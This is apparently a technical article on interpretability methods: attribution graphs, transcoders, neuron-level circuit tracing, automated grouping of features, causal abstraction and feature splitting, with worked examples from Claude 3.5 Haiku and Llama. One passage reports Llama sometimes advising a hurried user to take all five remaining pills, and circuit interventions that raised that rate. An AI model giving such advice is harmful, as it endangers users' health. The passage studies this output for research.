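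The more striking test replaced the middle step. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" activates a group of California features. The researchers went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability, when it had previously given "Austin" 98%. Lindsey and colleagues made the same kind of swap with other places:

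| Features that replaced Texas | Multiplier | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The later layers must be using the state features as an input when they look up the capital, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce these answers. The places that are not US states needed a larger multiplier, possibly because their features fit less well into this circuit. The swaps don't measure how much of the usual answer comes through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut. Interventions this strong can also push activations well outside their normal range.

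In these tests, the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. Before that layer, effects on other features automatically agree with the graph's direct edges, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, but the predictions were much worse for features many layers later.

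### What falls into the error terms

The Dallas graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples are therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but they are a biased sample of how the model usually works.

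One reason for the failures is that error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path that leads back to one can't be traced any further. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. For the 18-layer model, the figures were 11.5% and 88 features.

Two scores measure how much these errors matter in a graph. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, with influential nodes counting for more. In the invented example above, it would be about 94% for the Texas feature alone. The replacement score is stricter, measuring how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

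Ameisen and colleagues present one graph as representative of the 18-layer model. Its completeness score was 0.80, meaning that error terms supplied a fifth of the weighted input to individual nodes. Its replacement score was 0.61, meaning that 39% of the influence on the answer began in an error term. One-layer transcoders scored almost as well on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. Replacement scores are lower because small errors at each step add up over a long path.

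Pruning the graph loses more information. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70. Looser settings raised completeness to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to interpret.

The errors are too important to treat as noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes graphs in which removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupts the model. Sometimes the errors also hide what the researcher wants to find. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show where the features behind the refusal came from.

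The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter to an explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. A graph for that prompt alone would have missed this circuit. The researchers found it by comparing the prompt with one about an invented name, "Michael Batkin", and including features that were active for either name.

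### Why did attention look there?

The word "Dallas" and the point where Haiku has to produce "Austin" are at different token positions, so attention heads must carry information between them. The graph includes this information but takes the attention weights as given, so it cannot show why a head attended to "Dallas" and not to "Fact". The interventions also keep attention fixed, so they can't show this either.

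This loss is tolerable for the Dallas prompt, because the interesting step is from the city to the state. For other prompts, the choice of where to attend is the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally" but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the key step in the induction circuit. On this prompt, the method explains less than older methods did for much smaller models.

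Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting up the attention scores. A head's score, before softmax turns the scores into attention weights, is a product of the residual stream at two positions. If the stream at the query position is a sum of features uᵢ with activations aᵢ, and at the key position a sum of features vⱼ with activations bⱼ, then

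score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ QᵀK vⱼ)

plus some terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features. For instance, if the activations are 2 and 3 and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. This is the same expansion that explained the induction head's score earlier, except that the ingredients are now features with labels.

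The researchers also need to know which heads carried a given edge. Between features many layers apart, the number of possible chains of heads is enormous. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. A head h then contributes

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · A_h

to the edge from s to t, where A_h is its attention weight between the two positions. The disadvantage is that the graph no longer uses transcoders, so the influences that pass through MLPs are not linear any more and may apply only to the specific prompt.

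In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's or uncle's name by linking first names to the titles before them. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of where certain heads attend, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads, which they suspect is because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they fixed the attention of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

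The method also helped explain a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show why the model chose that option. The new analysis showed that the heads attend to options that carry a "correct answer" feature, especially when the prompt calls for a choice. Experiments that suppressed this feature on option B and added it to another option supported the explanation.

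This explanation of attention is still incomplete. Softmax weighs each position's score against the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the other words scored low. The expansion gives the scores at every position, but a researcher has to search them by hand for the important negative ones. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between tokens, which the features don't fully capture.

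### Tracing neurons instead

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and leave part of the computation unexplained, which raises the question of whether they are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own neurons instead, so there is nothing to reconstruct and no error term.

The method runs the model normally, then computes gradients backwards from the output while treating the nonlinear operations (the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and part of each neuron's activation function) as constants. Where two quantities multiply each other, each receives half the gradient to avoid counting the same contribution twice. A neuron's score is its activation times the resulting gradient. This resembles the estimate in edge attribution patching, but the altered gradients were more accurate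 here, and one backward pass is enough.

Arora and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons were nearly sufficient to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them nearly eliminated it. The neuron circuits were therefore about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute part of neurons' bad reputation to earlier comparisons that used the MLP's final output vector, which needs circuits about a hundred times larger than the neuron activations inside the MLP do.

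The team also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The circuit had 257 neurons, and the team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in the expected way. A single neuron in layer 23 had a surprisingly large effect. Across 50 questions of this type, scaling it could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

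A different method found the same steps in a different company's model, which is good evidence that the steps are not just a product of the transcoder. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had not chosen the 23 neurons by hand, already knowing Haiku's groups. Neuron tracing also holds the attention weights constant, so it can't explain how those weights are computed either.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons. But their test kept only neurons above a certain activation and set the rest to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the test didn't use gradient-based tracing on the neurons, so it doesn't settle which units are better for finding circuits.

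Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer a partial explanation for why both approaches work. They examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies typically accounted for around half of all feature activations. The copies were also the most reliable features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons.

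They then built a replacement model from only the most active neurons in each layer, plus a small trained correction. Its predictions matched the original model's more closely than the transcoder version's did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

Transcoders did capture fine detail better. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect specific two-word phrases, and checked whether the text that most strongly activated each feature contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with a transcoder and for almost none with neurons. When Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, whereas the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for red. These features are easier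 to read, but the researchers are not certain that the original model really represents them. For now, neurons look like a serious alternative for finding a circuit, and transcoders may still be worth the extra effort when the circuit's neurons are too ambiguous to label.

### Which models have researchers traced?

Most attribution graphs made outside Anthropic are for small models. The open Circuit Tracer library supports Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and a Llama model with a billion parameters, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reproduced the approach on a simple mechanism. It concluded in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* that cross-layer transcoders find interesting structure but may break a mechanism down differently from the model itself.

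Researchers have applied neuron-based tracing to larger models, probably in part because it requires no extra training. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling and grouping of neurons and repeated their analyses on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published a neuron graph for Gemma 3 27B. They studied the signs of distress that the model's text can show after a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible arithmetic puzzles. To keep the prompt short, they induced this state with a steering vector, then traced its effects to neurons associated with apology and distress. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is unclear how these models compare with it in size.

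Both of these larger models are dense, so every token passes through the same MLPs. Many of the strongest open models instead use a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. Results for mixture-of-experts models are still preliminary. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on them for now, because a transcoder should have at least four times as many features as the model has neurons, and these models have too many neurons for that to be practical.

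## How is a large graph grouped into a few readable parts?

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The Dallas graph was readable only because the researchers had merged its features into a handful of groups, which they call supernodes. The features in a supernode play the same role, so the researchers treat them as one part. For now, people mostly choose supernodes by hand, and their choices largely determine what the finished diagram looks like.

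### Merging features by hand

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, their 18-layer model completes the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters. The three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them.

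Features may activate on similar texts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, and the researchers group them by whichever similarity matters to the claim they want to make. They also prefer groups whose members promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction, because opposing effects can cancel out. If one member raised the logit of "Austin" by 1.0 and another lowered it by 0.9, the group's total effect would be only 0.1, and switching the whole group off would make both features look unimportant.

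Grouping features into supernodes relies heavily on judgement. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy". The simplified diagrams also leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, or how coherent the supernodes are. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors and by edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

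Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But an intervention on a supernode changes all its members at once, so it can succeed even if a few don't belong there.

### One sum at three scales

Two-digit addition is a good place to check a grouping because researchers can test every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign for every sum and plotted the results on a 100-by-100 square. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for certain last digits appears as a regular grid. The team used these plots to correct some labels it had based on sample texts. For example, it had labeled one feature as a feature for sums ending in 5, but it was for adding a number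 ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Their worked example is 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The macro-circuit is everything that turns the two numbers into 95. Lindsey and colleagues divide it into two meso-circuits that run in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding its last digit exactly. Each consists of features with a narrow job:

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
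|---|---|---|
| Detect a number to add | near 57 | ends in 9 |
| Recognise the pair | near 36 plus near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The first route raises the scores of numbers around 92. The second raises the scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Only 95 gets a large boost from both. The first route's estimate can be rough, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

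Unlike the addition method people learn at school, this one has no step for carrying the one. Yet when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described the school method. The graph for that longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before.

The features in the middle row work like entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs them. Before its threshold applies, a feature that reads the two numbers directly gets an input of the form

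s(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u(x) depends only on the first number, v(y) only on the second, and c is a constant. It follows that

s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. This means the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model first has to recognise particular pairs, and a later feature can combine the pairs that give the same result. In Haiku, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5.

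To test the division into routes, Ameisen and colleagues inverted groups of features, setting them to the negative of their normal activation. Inverting the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit route and left the rough-size route mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Inverting the rough-size features of the two input numbers weakened the estimate but not the last digit. This is good evidence that the routes are largely separate. The exact answers are harder to interpret, since inverting the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

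The answer of 98 also suggests that the model uses more than two routes. If it had only an estimate near 92 and a last digit of 8, the closest number ending in 8 would be 88. Something else must have kept the 9 in the tens place. Ameisen and colleagues draw three routes for the same sum, with a moderately precise estimate between the rough one and the last digit. Both diagrams simplify the same mechanism, but someone who had seen only the two-route version would probably have wrongly predicted 88.

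### Grouping by cause and effect

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. That is too slow for comparing thousands of prompts, so Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to automate the annotation.

ADAG describes each neuron by an attribution profile, which records the words that activate the neuron and the answers it promotes. If m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ the vector of input token i and yⱼ the logit of a possible answer j, the profile consists of

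input attribution to token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

contribution to answer j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Arora and colleagues found that labels based only on the text right around a neuron's activations miss a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions, a, and of their contributions, c. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and negative for opposed ones. The system replaces negative values with zero and combines the two by a harmonic mean:

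similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

With a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get a similarity of zero. ADAG averages the similarities over all prompts where both neurons appear. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. The researcher chooses the number of clusters.

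Finally, one language model writes descriptions of each cluster and another predicts the cluster's profile from each description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On eight human-made supernodes for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs, about the same as a human expert's 0.78. For outputs, they averaged 0.81 against the expert's 0.65, although the system kept the best of 20 attempts for each supernode.

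Arora and colleagues then ran the whole system on questions about state capitals, grouping the neurons into 64 clusters. Almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the answers, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods. But the clusters were only weakly separated, scoring 0.19 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1.

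On the Dallas question, switching off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Switching off another, "Dallas Texas", lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Arora and colleagues say this matches their earlier manual analysis. But in that analysis, Dallas and Texas were separate groups, and the step from one to the other was the main finding. A profile records only the words in the prompt and the final answers. Neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas both depend on the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin", so their profiles can look alike even though one set feeds the other. Labels such as "Las Vegas Nevada" and "Los Angeles California" suggest that other cities were also grouped with their states.

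The clusters were still useful for a problem that nobody had traced by hand. When a user in a hurry says they have five pills left and can't remember which to take, Llama sometimes advises taking all of them. Arora and colleagues traced variants of this prompt and divided the neurons into 20 clusters. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%. Doubling the activations of another cluster, which responds to the word "ridiculous", raised it to 90%. Both interventions also made more answers incoherent; the first raised the share from 5% to 21%.

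### Asking a language model to sort the features

Patel and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, instead of clustering. They give it short descriptions of the features, and it first proposes supernodes for the 50 features with the most influence on the output. It then sorts the remaining features into these groups, 50 at a time, and finally merges duplicates and removes irrelevant groups. Grouping a graph of about 80 nodes costs 3 to 6 cents.

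The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and had to pick its member from ten feature descriptions. It was right 67% of the time for human-made supernodes and 81% for automatic ones of roughly similar size. In another test, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activated a supernode's features, and it scored about 82% for both kinds. The first test probably favours the automatic supernodes, because GPT-5 mini formed them from descriptions. The two kinds look equally coherent in the second test, which uses the texts themselves.

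Patel and colleagues also tested the system on 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The system produced a supernode for the middle step in 97 of the graphs. Of the other three graphs, two contained relevant features that the system missed and one contained none. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying them raised it, so they had a causal effect on the answer as well as a plausible label.

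The system groups features by meaning and ignores their layers, their positions and the edges between them. A feature's meaning does not always match its role in the circuit. When Patel and colleagues tried it on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The instructions also tell GPT-5 mini to leave out features for grammar and sentence structure in almost all cases. This simplifies a graph about capitals, but it could remove the most interesting features from a graph about style.

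When annotation takes little effort, researchers can search for mechanisms without knowing in advance what to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had another model rate how interesting the graphs were, examined the top ten themselves, and chose two to present. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active even though the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have planned the river before naming it, but this hypothesis still needs to be tested with interventions.

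### Coarsening a graph in stages

ADAG and GPT-5 mini both produce a single layer of groups, whereas the addition circuit has parts within parts. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, propose a method called HAGD (Hierarchical Attribution Graph Decomposition) that builds several levels. If A is the matrix of edge weights and D is a diagonal matrix of each node's total edge weight, the method computes

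L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each node coordinates that place strongly connected nodes close together. HAGD merges each cluster of nodes into a supernode and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph. A separate neural network then works down from the coarsest level, selecting which supernodes to expand.

ADAG uses the same kind of matrix, but its links mean that two neurons have similar roles, while HAGD's links mean that one feature influences another. For example, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" strongly drives one for "sum ends in 5", so HAGD would tend to group them. Its clusters should therefore look more like paths through the graph than sets of interchangeable features, which makes HAGD a sensible way to look for meso-circuits.

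The results are much less convincing than the idea. Uddin and colleagues report circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, a 347-node circuit supposedly preserves 82% of the performance on modular arithmetic. This percentage is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, which they don't give. If the full model is close to chance, 82% of its accuracy means very little. They list parity and sorting as test tasks but report no results for either. They also give a margin of ±2.3% for their headline figure of 91%, but leave confidence intervals to future work.

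Some of the numbers Uddin and colleagues report can't be right. The running time for the largest model is 28,400 seconds, or about eight hours, in one table and 28.4 hours in another. They also report an exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small that took four hours, although even 100 nodes allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Their proof that HAGD is fast covers only the number of steps in the search, not whether the search finds the right circuit. Until someone reproduces the results, they are not good evidence that the method works on large models.

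### Starting from an algorithm

All these methods start with small parts and combine them, whereas causal abstraction starts with an algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm with named variables, then looks for activations in the model that play the role of each variable. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

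The main test is the interchange intervention, which uses two prompts, a base b and a source s. The researcher picks a variable V in the algorithm and a set of activations Z that might represent it. They use activation patching to copy Z from a run on the source into a run on the base. They also run the algorithm on the base, but with V set to the value it has for the source. If Z really represents V, the two answers should agree. The usual score is the share of prompt pairs for which

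Model(b, with Z from s) = Algorithm(b, with V from s)

Ordinary patching only asks how much the answer changes, while an interchange intervention requires it to change to one particular value.

This experiment could separate two explanations of how a model adds, although the Haiku studies did not run it. Suppose the base is 36 + 59 and the source is 21 + 12. The school algorithm includes a carry, which is 1 for the base and 0 for the source. Replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the answer from 95 to 85. The two-route algorithm includes the last digit of the sum, which is 5 for the base and 3 for the source. Replacing that digit changes the answer to 93. If copying some set of activations from the source turned 95 into 93, and had the equivalent effect for many other pairs, those activations would represent the last digit. If no set of activations behaved like a carry, that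 would count against the school algorithm.

The Texas and California experiment from the previous section was close to an interchange intervention, with the state as the variable. It differed mainly because the researchers amplified the new features beyond their normal strength and tried only a few replacements.

A top-down method can only test algorithms that someone has thought of. A researcher who knew only the school method would look for a carry, fail to find one, and not learn that the model estimates the rough size of the sum instead. A successful match can also be incomplete. Activations could behave exactly like the "state" variable in the Dallas question even though the model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Causal scrubbing, a related test, is stricter about such omissions because it also replaces whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. A flexible enough search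 for Z may also find activations that match on the prompts used in the search but not on new ones.

Working from the bottom up can reveal unexpected mechanisms, such as the two routes. But it misses anything the chosen features don't capture, and it produces a labeled diagram rather than a rule that gives an answer for every input. It seems best to draw candidate variables from an attribution graph, then test them with interchange interventions on new prompts.

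### From one prompt to others

A supernode made for one prompt is most useful if it also applies to others. The evidence on this is mixed, and some of the best comes from addition. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45.

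The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. That volume was published in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected from the addition circuit.

The same feature can play different roles in different prompts. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as a step towards 27. The label "say 9" would fit these features in a plain sum, but it describes only half of what they do here.

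Other groups have hardly any fixed members. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode would therefore need different members for different prompts. The problem got worse with larger transcoders, whose features are more specific.

ADAG avoids part of this problem by clustering over many prompts at once. Its "capital city first token" cluster had much the same function in questions about Texas and California, and switching it off made the model name the state instead of the capital in both cases. However, these questions all follow one template, so they are a fairly easy test.

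Another option is to ignore individual prompts and look at the weights that connect features. For two features in a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight as

V(s, t) = (Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}) · eₜ

This is the connection strength from the attribution graph without the routes through attention heads, so it is the same for every prompt. Unfortunately, millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have a large virtual weight by accident even though they are never active together. One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

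V(s, t) · E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations and E is the average over many texts. Using this formula made the connections of a "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret. The formula works badly for inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as the other.

For addition, a simpler remedy is to keep only the features that are active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues found most prompt-independent connections hard to understand outside such narrow domains. The missing attention routes also matter because they include the step that brings the two numbers to the equals sign.

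## How far down can the parts be split?

Researchers split the addition circuit into routes and the routes into features. They stopped at features because those were the units the transcoder produced. A different transcoder would have produced different features, so it isn't clear that these are the lowest level, or that a lowest level exists.

### Features that split and go missing

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one broad feature often turns into several narrow ones, which they call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early example. A small sparse autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

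Splitting can do harm as well as add detail, because the penalty on active features can reward combinations that the model doesn't treat as units. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with three values each. A small dictionary would have six features, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one.

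If the blue and square directions are perpendicular, have length one and are both present with strength 1, the sparsity penalty for two separate features is

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

A combined feature points along the sum of the colour and shape directions, which has length √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Separate and combined features both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training will favour the combined features because of their lower penalty if the dictionary has enough room, even if no later part of the model uses colour and shape together.

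The same penalty causes absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues named in 2024. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, its own feature can also carry the S direction, and the general feature can stay off. An attribution graph for a spelling question would then show one mechanism for "short" and another for most S words, even though the difference is only in the dictionary.

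The dictionary also depends on the random values at the start of training. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work in which the individual features of sparse autoencoders varied between independent training runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues measured the effect for transcoders on a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). When they matched each feature with its closest counterpart from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 for one-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. An average of 1 would mean that every feature had an exact match.

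*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the most dominant features in hundreds of sparse autoencoders were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that were active most often typically supplied 7.8% of the activation. Stronger sparsity also tended to go with higher dominance, so it may concentrate activation in a few broad features instead of breaking them up. The features with the largest influence in an attribution graph may therefore have the least reliable labels.

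### Testing for canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether some dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). They tested completeness by stitching, which means adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If it rises, the stitched dictionary represents the same information twice, and the new feature should replace old ones.

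Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified features by cosine similarity. For GPT-2 Small, a feature counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding new features improved the reconstruction on average at each doubling from 768 up to 12,288, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarse.

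To test whether features can be split further, the team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 features. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each original feature. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time.

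This is good evidence that many features can be split further, but weaker evidence about what they split into, because the meta-features accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Researchers also chose the meta autoencoder's size and designed it to favor sparse descriptions, so there is no better reason to treat its parts as the bottom level than there was for the original features.

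Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task, so how far to split features depends on the question. A single "Texas" feature is enough to explain the Dallas answer. A researcher studying how a model imitates legal prose might want one feature for legal language in general, or dozens for particular kinds of clause.

### When the unit is a curve

Some quantities, such as the length of a line of text, have no natural smallest part. To continue text wrapped at a fixed width, as in an old email, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must work out how many characters the line contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does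 this.

The researchers found that the character count lies along a curve in a low-dimensional part of the residual stream, with similar counts close together. Sparse features cover overlapping stretches of the curve. One might be active at around 40 characters and the next at around 50, much as a place cell in an animal's brain is active when the animal is in one part of a room.

Attention heads then compare the count with the line width by twisting one curve relative to the other. A simplified version on a circle shows why this works. Put count i at the angle iφ and width k at the angle kφ, and let a head rotate the count by a further δφ. The dot product of the two vectors is then

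cos((k − i − δ)φ)

This is largest when exactly δ characters are left on the line (ignoring repeats after a full turn). Heads with different values of δ can together estimate the remaining space. Haiku then represents this space and the length of the next word in roughly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers supported this account with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the count.

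The curve and the list of features describe the same activations. The features give an approximate position on the curve, and an attribution graph can trace them. But the graph has to represent the twist as many edges between pairs of features, while the curve describes it as one operation. A larger dictionary would cut the curve into shorter stretches without ever reaching a smallest one. The features split in this case because the underlying quantity is continuous, so the splitting is not evidence of hidden parts.

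Aspects of style such as formality also vary by degree. If a model represents each of them along a curve, separate features for "slightly formal" and "very formal" would divide that curve arbitrarily, and a researcher would do better to look for whatever moves the model along it.

### Splitting the weights

Features describe the states a model passes through, but the weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a version called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

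W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each term, or subcomponent, measures how far the input points along v_c and writes that amount along u_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An extra term holds the difference between the matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, and training keeps it small.

A separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m_c, which can take any value from g_c to 1, and requires the model's predictions to stay about the same. A subcomponent with a g_c of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with a g_c of 0 must have little effect on the predictions whether it is on, off or anywhere in between. Training tries random masks and also searches for the masks that change the predictions most. Other penalties keep the number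 of necessary subcomponents low and discourage subcomponents from being necessary too often.

This requirement discourages feature splitting. Suppose a decomposition replaced one general mechanism with ten near-copies, each for a different context, and marked only one copy as necessary at a time. The masks could turn the other nine back on, which would make the output much too large.

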